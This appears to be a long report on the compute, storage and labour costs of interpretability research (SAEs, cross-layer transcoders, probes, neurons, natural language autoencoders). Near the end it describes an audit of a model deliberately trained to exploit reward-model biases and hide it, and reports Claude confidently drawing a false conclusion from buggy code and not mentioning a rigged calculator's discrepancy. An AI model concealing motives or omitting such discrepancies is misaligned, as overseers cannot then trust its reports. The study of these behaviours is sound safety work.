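The table assumes an improvement from 7.5% to 50% and a price of $2 per H100-hour. At $50 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $2,000. The last column uses $10,000 as an illustrative cost for a senior engineer at a company.

| Training run | H100-hours at 7.5% | H100-hours at 50% | Saving per run | Runs to recover $2,000 | Runs to recover $10,000 |
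|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 16,384 latents, Gemma 2 2B, 4 billion stored activations | 6.7 | 1 | $11 | About 180 | About 880 |
| CLT, 1 million latents, Llama-3.2-1B | 136 | 20 | $232 | 9 | 44 |
| CLT, 2 million latents, Gemma 2 2B | 1,400 | 210 | $2,380 | 1 | 5 |
| SAE, 1 million latents, Gemma 2 2B, 16 billion tokens | 2,000 | 300 | $3,400 | 1 | 3 |
| CLT, 5 million latents, Gemma 2 9B | 25,600 | 3,844 | $43,600 | 1 | 1 |

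For a few narrow SAEs, running slow code is cheaper than paying an engineer to speed it up. For a single CLT on Gemma 2 2B, a week of optimization at the lower labour cost saves just enough compute to pay for itself. Hyperparameter tuning increases the savings because each trial also runs faster.

One week may not be enough to reach 50% utilisation, but the first improvements save the most. Going from 7.5% to 15% gives 59% of the saving in the table. In the EleutherAI test that Lindsey and colleagues report, a faster way of selecting latents raised utilisation from 47.8% to 53.8%. The same gain would save only about $49 on the Gemma 2 2B CLT, so it would take 41 runs to recover the $2,000 cost of a week's engineering.

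Faster code also shortens the wait for results. On 16 H100s, the Gemma 2 2B CLT takes 3.6 days to train at 7.5% utilisation and 13 hours at 50%. Five attempts, one after another, would take 18 days at the lower utilisation and just under three days at the higher.

### Have coding agents reduced the work?

AI agents that write and run code now do some of this work, but direct measurements of the time they save in interpretability are hard to find. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* reports that all of the company's researchers and engineers use AI tools daily. This required the company to build internal infrastructure for agents and its staff to spend significant time learning to work with them.

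*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, from 2026, is the most detailed first-hand account. Its author, apparently Chanin again, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on an artificial benchmark whose true concepts are known. Claude repeatedly chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and reported the result. Overnight, it raised the F1 score, which measures how accurately latents detect the true concepts, from 0.88 to 0.95. After another day with occasional human suggestions, the score reached 0.97, matching classifiers trained on the correct answers.

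This saved the author from checking on an experiment every hour. Claude also found and adapted a 2010 algorithm that the author did not know about. Several other improvements were the author's suggestions or options already in his or her code. One was to lower the number of active latents gradually during training, as the Llama Scope team had done in 2024.

Claude also introduced a silent bug that meant one experiment tested nothing, then confidently concluded that the idea did not work. It found the bug only after the author told it to check whether the code was running.

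The benchmark suits an agent unusually well because training an SAE takes about 20 minutes on one GPU and produces a clear score. Results on real language models have been mixed, and the 2010 algorithm failed at the setting that had worked on the benchmark. Properly evaluating a single change on a real model can cost over $1,000 in compute, so cheaper coding does little to reduce the cost of testing an idea. One reader also pointed out that an agent that tries many ideas on one benchmark will find some that score well by chance, and the author agreed that this had probably happened.

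Agents may help more with utilisation, where a program can measure success directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. Dictionary training that runs at 7.5% utilisation could not become 52 times as fast without reducing the FLOPs, because raising utilisation to 100% would make it only about 13 times as fast.

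If an agent reduced the week of optimisation to one day of supervision, at $400, the Llama CLT would recover the cost after two runs instead of nine. Whether agents save that much time is uncertain. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined a month of coding sessions by seven technical staff, who were not specifically working on interpretability. It says its estimates of time saved are probably too high, partly because the transcripts exclude tasks that people did without AI.

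## Which projects can a university group afford?

A university group with one eight-GPU machine can run most dictionary projects on models with up to about 2 billion parameters. It can also study larger models if someone else has published dictionaries for them. For bigger training runs, getting enough GPUs at the same time can be harder than paying for them.

### What do GPUs and storage cost now?

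The $2 per H100-hour assumed so far was about right in January 2026 but is now too low. Figures from the data company Silicon Data, quoted in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), put the price close to $3 by August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites another data company, Ornn, as reporting a 35% rise since January, which would put the price at about $2.70.

Small customers often pay more than this. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists H100s at $4.50 an hour on demand. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the company raised the price from $3.85 on 1 October. One-year contracts are cheaper, though SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that their price rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. At $2.35, eight GPUs cost $165,000 a year, and the contract costs less than on-demand rental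 at $4.50 only if the group uses the GPUs more than 52% of the time.

Nebius also rents out spare H100s from $0.79 an hour. The price can change every 15 minutes, and the company can take the machines back at any time, so they suit programs that save their progress often. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports one Chinese quote of 3.4 million yuan to buy an H100 machine. That equals 40 months of rent at the highest price in the Yangtze River Delta, not counting electricity and staff.

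Storage prices vary even more than GPU prices. The table combines Nebius's price list with figures from Akave (2026), a competitor of Backblaze and Wasabi, and from *cheapest object storage 2026* (2026).

| Service | Dollars per terabyte-month | Other charges or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Backblaze | 6.95 | Downloads above three times the stored amount cost $10 per TB |
| Wasabi | 7.99 | 90-day minimum |
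| Nebius object storage | 13.70 | $14 per TB of outgoing traffic |
| Google Cloud | 20 | About $120 per TB downloaded |
| Amazon S3 | 23 | About $90 per TB downloaded |
| Nebius shared filesystem | 74.50 | None listed |

The snapshot price used earlier, $1.71 per terabyte per day, is about $51 per terabyte per month, nearly four times the price of Nebius' object storage. Cheaper storage and more expensive GPUs both make saving activations more attractive. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, recomputing a billion activations costs about $13 on demand, which would pay for storing them for six days in object storage, compared with one or two days at the earlier prices.

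Cheap storage can still be expensive to use if the GPUs are at another company, because of transfer fees. Moving 11 TB of activations out of Amazon's cloud once costs about $990.

### What hardware do university groups use?

Published papers give some idea of the computing hardware academics have. Draye and colleagues, who work mostly at universities and research institutes, trained their CLT on one machine with eight H100s. They acknowledge computing resources from the Province of Ontario, the Canadian government and companies that sponsor the Vector Institute in Toronto.

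Kaneko and colleagues, at the university MBZUAI, trained every dictionary for their eight main models with five random seeds, which takes 250 A100-hours for end-to-end SAEs on Gemma 2 2B alone. They also trained sparse-to-sparse dictionaries for the larger Mistral-7B, but with only one seed and no competing methods. This took 28.6 hours on eight A100s, or 229 A100-hours.

A typical group probably has less compute than these papers suggest, because groups without enough compute do not publish such experiments. Compute also limits industrial researchers. Zhuo and colleagues timed their training on 128 GPUs but still lacked the compute to train larger cross-layer transcoders.

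University computing centres may charge less than commercial providers. SMM reports that a university in northwestern China charged 1.2 yuan an hour for an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, while a rental platform charged 1.92 yuan. SMM warns against comparing the two prices directly because universities have different costs and subsidies.

An eight-H100 machine provides 5,760 GPU-hours in a 30-day month, worth about $17,000 at $3 an hour or $26,000 at $4.50. Its 640 GB of combined GPU memory limits CLT projects more than the number of hours does.

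### Projects by cost

Most projects need more than one training run, so the table multiplies the compute for each project by three to cover the final run, one failed run, and small trials that together use as much compute as another run. The cost ranges are based on prices of $3 to $4.50 per H100-hour. The last column gives the number of GPUs needed to hold the weights, gradients and optimizer state, in full precision unless stated otherwise.

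| H100-hours per run | Project | One run | Cost with factor of three | Fewest H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | Six SAEs, 16,384 latents each, one layer of Gemma 2 2B | 0.9 | $8–12 | 1 |
| Under 10 | 100 graphs from a published CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base | 3 | $29–43 | 1 |
| Tens to hundreds | CLT, 1 million latents, Llama-3.2-1B | 136 | $1,200–1,800 | 5 |
| Tens to hundreds | CLT, 2 million latents, Gemma 2 2B | 210 | $1,900–2,800 | 14 |
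| Tens to hundreds | SAE, 1 million latents, one layer of Gemma 2 2B | 300 | $2,700–4,100 | 1, at reduced precision |
| Thousands | CLT, 5 million latents, Gemma 2 9B | 3,844 | $35,000–52,000 | 81 |
| Thousands | CLT, 1.2 million latents, Qwen3-8B-Base | 4,900 | $44,000–66,000 | 19 |
| Hundreds of thousands | CLT, 30 million latents, Kimi K2 | 367,000 | $3.3–5.0 million | 1,376 |

The Llama and Qwen training figures are based on measured speeds, though ByteDance did not name the GPUs it used for Qwen. The other figures are based on an assumed utilisation of 50%. At 7.5% utilisation, the CLT for Gemma 2 2B would take 1,400 H100-hours per run, and the full project would cost $12,600 to $18,900.

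Any university group can afford projects that take under 10 H100-hours. Projects that take tens to hundreds of H100-hours cost less than a month of a researcher's time at $50 an hour. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Gemma 2 2B is cheap but does not fit on one eight-GPU machine, so the group needs a second machine or a narrower dictionary.

For projects that take thousands of H100-hours, finding the GPUs may be the main problem. The CLT for Gemma 2 9B needs at least 81 GPUs, and SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s or H200s together in early 2026. Half the providers it asked had none left.

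A narrower CLT could bring an 8-billion-parameter model within reach of a single machine. Suppose the group sets aside a quarter of the 640 GB for intermediate results and the language model, and uses 12 bytes per weight (16-bit weights and gradients with 32-bit optimizer state). The remaining 480 GB holds 40 billion weights. For Qwen3-8B-Base, with 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the total number of latents is then

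$$M = \frac{2 \times 4 \times 10^{10}}{4{,}096 \times (36+3)} \approx 500{,}000$$

or about 14,000 per layer. By ByteDance's scaling law, this CLT would leave about 31% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27% for the one with 32,768 latents per layer. Both widths are within the range that Zhuo and colleagues tested. Training on 3.2 billion tokens would take about 430 H100-hours at 50% utilisation, or just over two days on the machine. At 7.5% it would take 15 days.

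The factor of three assumes that the group trains one dictionary with a known method. Comparing methods takes more runs. Zhuo and colleagues trained four kinds of CLT at full width, then varied the width and the number of active latents. This required at least six full-width runs and one narrower one, not counting repeated attempts to tune JumpReLU. Even at their fastest measured speed, six full-width runs would take 29,400 GPU-hours and cost $88,000 to $132,000 at H100 prices.

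One published figure greatly understates the compute a CLT needs and isn't a safe basis for a budget. Kaneko and colleagues list 34.4 hours on one A100 for a CLT on Gemma 2 2B. At the width they describe (36,864 latents in each of 26 layers), the CLT would have 32 billion weights. Training it at full precision would take about 0.5 TB of memory, more than six times what the GPU has.

### A budget for a cross-layer transcoder on a 1-billion-parameter model

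Suppose a group wants to repeat the Llama-3.2-1B run and use the CLT to explain roughly ten of the model's behaviours. If a quarter of graphs give a satisfying explanation, as Anthropic's researchers found, the group needs about 40 graphs. The budget uses Nebius's on-demand prices and $50 an hour for labour.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | 10 H100-hours | $45 |
| Storing activations on a shared filesystem | 11 TB for one month | $820 |
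| Training, including failed and trial runs | 408 H100-hours | $1,836 |
| Describing every latent and scoring 1,000 | 1.05 million latents | $170 |
| Computing and testing graphs | 5 H100-hours | $23 |
| Setting up, debugging and tuning | 160 hours of work | $8,000 |
| Reading 40 graphs | 80 hours of work | $4,000 |
| Designing and interpreting tests | 40 hours of work | $2,000 |
| **Total** | | **$16,894** |

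The working hours for set-up and testing are assumptions, and a group new to multi-GPU training could easily need twice as long for set-up. The allowance for collecting activations is generous. Running the model on 300 million tokens takes less than half an hour at 50% utilisation, but compressing the data and writing them to disk takes longer. The description cost is based on using a cheap model to write the descriptions and a frontier model to score the sample. Scoring all the descriptions, even with the cheap model, would add about $2,000.

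Labour accounts for 83% of the project's cost. If GPU prices doubled, the project would cost only 11% more. If the group owns the GPUs and doctoral students do the work, the extra spending could be under $1,000, but the project would still take seven weeks of somebody's time.

Each satisfying explanation costs about $1,700 on average. Once the CLT is ready, each further explanation costs about $600, which covers four more graphs and their tests. It therefore makes sense to study many prompts with the same CLT.

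For this money, the group should get a CLT about as good as those usually published. Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain about 70% to 80% of the variance, with a replacement score of 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95.

### When are published weights enough?

The group in this example could use Google DeepMind's free CLT for Gemma 3 1B instead of training its own. If the research question is about small language models in general, Gemma may work as well as Llama. Set-up would take one week instead of four, and the project would cost about $8,000, nearly all of it for labour.

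Reuse saves even more for larger models. Training the dictionaries for the Gemma 3 base models would take an estimated 126,000 H100-hours, which would now cost $380,000 to $570,000. A researcher can instead download them and load an SAE with a few lines of code. For work that does not involve full circuits, McDougall and colleagues generally recommend SAEs with 64,000 or 256,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60. They also recommend the four layers for which they trained the widest choice of dictionaries.

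A group studying circuits in an 8-billion-parameter model can use ByteDance's published CLT instead of training its own, which saves 4,900 GPU-hours, or $15,000 to $22,000, for a single successful run. The CLT's quality varies by layer, and its FVU is close to 40% or higher in layers 15 to 19. A graph whose important steps happen in those layers may have large reconstruction errors, which a group can fix only by training a better CLT. The published CLT is for the base model, so a researcher who studies how a chat model refuses requests would first have to test whether it works on that model.

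Published dictionaries are of little use for models they don't cover, such as new releases, models that a group trained itself, and the intermediate checkpoints needed to study how a circuit develops during training. For these models, SAEs and per-layer transcoders are the affordable choice because a group can train them one layer at a time. The Mistral experiment shows that covering every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model is possible in little more than a day on eight A100s, at least with modest dictionary widths and amounts of training data.

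Researchers studying specialised text may also need to train new dictionaries, since a concept that was rare in the original training data probably has no latent of its own. Training an SAE with 16,384 latents on a billion tokens of medical text, at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, takes just over three H100-hours, which costs $10 to $14. Collecting suitable text would probably be harder than training the SAE.

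Research on dictionary designs nearly always requires training. Published collections differ in their data, width, sparsity and tuning, so comparing two of them can't show which design is better. A fair comparison requires training every design under the same conditions, as Kaneko and colleagues did. A group can do this on small models with little compute. Training ordinary SAEs for GPT-2 Large with five seeds took about 10 A100-hours. However, the design that performs best on GPT-2 Large may not perform best on a larger model.

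Repeated training is also the only way to test whether a finding depends on a particular dictionary. If a graph contains a surprising step, a second CLT trained from a different seed would help show whether the step comes from the language model or from the first CLT. Another run costs $400 to $600 for the Llama CLT and at least $15,000 for Qwen3-8B-Base.

### What has become cheaper since 2024?

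Renting an H100 costs about as much as it did two years ago. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites a Silicon Data index of $3.06 an hour in September 2024 and $2.36 in June 2025. The price then fell below $2 before returning to nearly $3. A budget of $1,000 bought about 330 H100-hours in September 2024, just over 500 in January 2026 and about 330 again in August. Some customers still pay less than before, since Crosley puts the highest prices of late 2024 at $8 an hour.

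Newer GPUs do not always lower the cost. The B200, from the generation after the H100, rents for about 1.9 times as much, according to Silicon Data's figures and Nebius' price list. It saves money only if the training program runs more than 1.9 times as fast on a B200, which is unlikely if the program spends much of its time waiting for the disk.

Storage has become slightly more expensive. Winter (2023) reports in *Wasabi and Backblaze raised prices 17%* that Backblaze charged $6 per terabyte-month from October 2023 and Wasabi charged $6.99. Backblaze now charges 16% more and Wasabi 14% more. Wasabi (2026) attributes its latest increase to the cost of storage hardware, energy and data centres.

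The table compares the main costs in 2024 with those in 2026.

| Component | 2024 | 2026 | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-hour | $3.06 | Close to $3 | Prices fell, then demand recovered |
| Terabyte-month of low-cost storage | $6.00–6.99 | $6.95–7.99 | More expensive hardware and energy |
| Scoring a million descriptions, open-weight model | $12,600 | $1,870 | Cheaper models and a batch discount |
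| Scoring a million descriptions, frontier model | $117,000 | $78,100, or $156,000 without the batch discount | Batch discount |
| Dictionaries for every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model | None in Gemma Scope | Free for Gemma 3 | Published weights |
| CLT for a 1-billion-parameter model | No published method | Free for Gemma 3; $1,200–1,800 to train for Llama | New method, open code and published weights |

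Better methods have reduced the compute for some projects, by about 16-fold in theory for a narrow SAE that reuses stored activations and by 2.9-fold per training step for ByteDance's CLT. Lower precision has roughly doubled the width that fits on one H100.

These gains apply to different projects, so multiplying them would not give a general rate of progress. Some of the largest savings date back to at least mid-2024, when OpenAI was already using sparse kernels. The language model's forward pass still takes as many FLOPs as before, which limits the savings on narrow SAEs.

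Freely released dictionary weights have made the largest difference for university groups, which can now study every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model without training anything. But the saving applies only to models for which a company has released dictionaries.

The cost of human work has changed least. Open libraries have shortened the set-up, and a language model can group the latents in a graph for 5 to 60 cents. But someone still has to choose the prompts, check the groups against the original text and design tests that could prove the explanation wrong. Reading the 40 graphs in the example, at two hours each, costs more than twice as much as all the project's GPU time.

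## When will a cheaper method do?

Some questions can be answered without training a new dictionary. For a few cents of GPU time, a linear probe (a simple classifier) can detect a concept the researcher already has in mind. A model's own neurons can be studied without any extra training, and recent work suggests they are easier to interpret than most researchers believed in 2023. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, describe activations in words, but training one costs about as much as training a wide SAE.

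### Detecting a known concept

A linear probe turns an activation $x$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The researcher supplies activations labelled by whether they contain the concept, and training adjusts the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ until the scores match the labels. For Gemma 2 2B, a probe has 2,305 numbers to learn, while the narrowest Gemma Scope SAE has about 75 million.

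Suppose a group wants to fit a probe using 10,000 labelled prompts of 200 tokens each. Running Gemma 2 2B on all of them takes about 21 seconds on an H100 at 50% utilisation, which costs 2 or 3 cents, and fitting the probe adds almost nothing. Labelling the prompts by hand costs far more, because at 30 seconds each it takes 83 hours, or about $4,200 at $50 an hour. A cheap language model could label them for under a dollar, though someone would have to check a sample of the labels.

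In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs improve on ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Ordinary probes, which use the original activations, were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes limited to one SAE latent failed to fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it well but did clearly worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Probes on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

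The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority, although it kept using them and released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues reply that negative results like these apply to acting on known concepts, but not to discovering unknown ones. The DeepMind researchers knew which concept they wanted and had labels for it. A probe for harmful intent can't reveal that the model also represents the user's native language, because nobody labeled that.

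Probes also can't show how a model uses a concept. An activation may contain information that has no effect on the answer.

### Reading the neurons directly

In most recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP block, and $g$ and $u$ are two of the neuron's vectors, both learned in training. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The second factor can have either sign, so the activation can too. The neuron multiplies one fixed output vector by $a$ and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes the model in the opposite direction from a positive one. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one of these two signs. Every neuron therefore has two poles, which may need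 separate descriptions.

Ameisen and colleagues expected that graphs drawn with raw neurons would be useful, and later work supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and they built a complete procedure for tracing circuits with neurons. On a much smaller scale, the forum post *do we need sparsity afterall* describes about 20 hours of experiments on the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, without an SAE or a full attribution graph. It reports that small sets of neurons have large effects on the output, but expresses less confidence that people can interpret such neurons or that they exist for other tasks. At $50 an hour, the work would cost about $1,000.

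Neurons can also serve as detectors when there are no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons based on each neuron's description, the passages that activate it and its effect on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

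The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggests why neurons once looked worse. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both of these seemingly unrelated contexts, but its automated description, which is based on what activates it, doesn't mention the name. When Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream, they found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

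### Do 90% of neuron poles have one job?

Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who earlier led a project on automated interpretation at OpenAI, makes the boldest claim for neurons. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B do a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. He estimates that another 7% do two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

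His explanation is that neurons grow by generalising. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might take it for an arbitrary mixture. Similarly, he argues that a famous neuron in an image model, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, detects V shapes.

Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns against relying on the exact percentages. The percentages depend on what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one or two, and on how many weak activations are included. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His tool also mistakenly reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron where the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next, because the tool used only the text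 before each activation. In smaller samples he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

News reports compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's OpenAI project found interpretable in 2023. The newsletter writer thezvi objects that the two figures aren't comparable. The 1.7% is for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model without gated neurons, and it counts neurons whose automatic explanations passed a numerical test. The 90% counts poles with one main function. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata found that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, so most of the rise from 1.7% to 90% must come from better tools and a different definition, not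 from newer models.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Several of the example neurons still seem to him to have more than one meaning. He also told Hindustan Times that knowing part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may do something quite different in combination with another.

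Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), adds support for the claim but also narrows it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues traced which neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, drive each neuron and which use its output, then grouped these connections into a few computational roles. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some had several unrelated ones. Cammarata is also an author of this paper, so it isn't an independent check.

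They also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, as the earlier tests of latent descriptions showed. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions are therefore useful for strong activations, but there is less evidence that they are useful for weak ones.

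Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 other open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises about twentyfold. Based on the two models' sizes, it rises from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 287,000. Even if each neuron has a single function that is easy to describe, a model that uses 287,000 of them for every token may still be hard to understand.

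### What neurons would do to the budget

If Cammarata is right, there is no training to pay for. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or 1.64 million neurons. A CLT with the same number of latents would have 281 billion weights. Training it would take the memory of at least 57 H100s, and one run on 3 billion tokens would take 2,800 H100-hours at 50% utilisation, or $8,400 to $12,600. The neurons only need to be described, which would cost about $290 for all 3.3 million poles at the DeepSeek V4 Flash prices used earlier. Scoring the descriptions would add $6,100.

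For a small model, using neurons instead of a CLT mostly saves labour. The budget for a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B came to $16,894. Using neurons removes the costs of collecting activations, storage and training, and could cut set-up from four weeks to one. The total would fall to about $8,100, almost the same as with a published CLT, provided the graphs are no harder to read. If each of the 40 graphs took four hours instead of two, the extra time would cancel nearly half of the saving.

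Graphs built from neurons may or may not be harder to read than graphs built from the latents of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Tigges and colleagues kept 320 expert neurons per layer for each token, while ByteDance's CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base uses an average of 10 latents per layer. A graph with 32 times as many nodes needs 32 times as many backward passes, and its adjacency matrix has about 1,000 times as many entries. But the 320 neurons have to preserve the model's predictions on all kinds of text, and Arora and colleagues' results suggest that far fewer may matter for one answer. The CLT also uses so few latents partly because it leaves 27% of the variance unexplained.

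Mixture-of-experts models have far more neurons to describe. Kimi K2 has about 47 million, so describing and scoring all their poles would cost around $185,000 even with the cheap model. Describing and scoring the latents of a CLT with 30 million latents would cost a third as much, but training the CLT once would cost at least $1.1 million.

Neurons also exist only in the MLP blocks. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need other tools for attention and the residual stream (*Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution).

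### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the latents of an SAE with a written description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone, and needs only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

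Both copies first train on Claude's summaries of ordinary text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor come close to the original activation, while the reconstructor learns from its errors. The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions turned into gibberish even as reconstruction improved.

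For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100s and reduced the FVU from 62% to 29%. That is 576 H100-hours, or $1,700 to $2,600, for one layer, not including the first stage of training. An SAE with a million latents for the same model would take about 600 H100-hours to train on 16 billion tokens by the dense formula, not counting forward passes.

An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, which takes some 2,400 times as many FLOPs as encoding the activation with that SAE. At Anthropic's price for output from Opus 5.5, 500 tokens cost one cent, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would cost $100. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of anything much longer. To test whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being evaluated, they sampled 50 tokens from each conversation. Describing those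 would cost 50 cents per conversation at the same price. The team has released its code, along with trained NLAs for several open models, so groups working with those models can skip the training.

The best evidence for NLAs comes from an audit of a model with a known hidden motive. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers during training. The model learned to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew about these biases and was exploiting them.

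Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help with or without that access. One SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the model's odd habits. This weakens the argument that SAEs are the right tool for finding unknown concepts, though the SAE had been trained only on general text. In an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents.

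The result has other limits. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they often found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found, and an NLA trained at a later layer never mentioned the biased scoring systems. Checking several layers would require training a separate NLA for each. Anthropic developed the method, ran the comparison and used its own model to grade the reports, under rules it had changed to give credit for evidence from inside the model.

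NLA outputs also often contain made-up details. For a text about Korean history, one output included a historical source that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

### Choosing by question

| Question | Start with | Cost | Train a dictionary if |
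|---|---|---|---|
| Is a known concept present? | A linear probe | Cents of GPU time, plus labels | Labels are unavailable and neurons detect the concept poorly |
| What unexpected concepts are present? | A published SAE or NLA, or neurons | Free downloads; about one cent per activation for a large NLA | No published tool covers the model and there is too much text for an NLA |
| How did the model compute this answer? | Neurons or a published transcoder | Mostly labour, about $600 per explanation with a finished CLT | The neuron graph is too large to read, or its main steps make no sense |

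If a group does have to train a dictionary for tracing, per-layer transcoders are the cheaper first choice.

The methods also work in sequence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, but an NLA can't show which of the two numbers produced the reply. An attribution graph can, and in this one a latent for numbers ending in 91, active while the model read the question, outweighed a latent for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's result.
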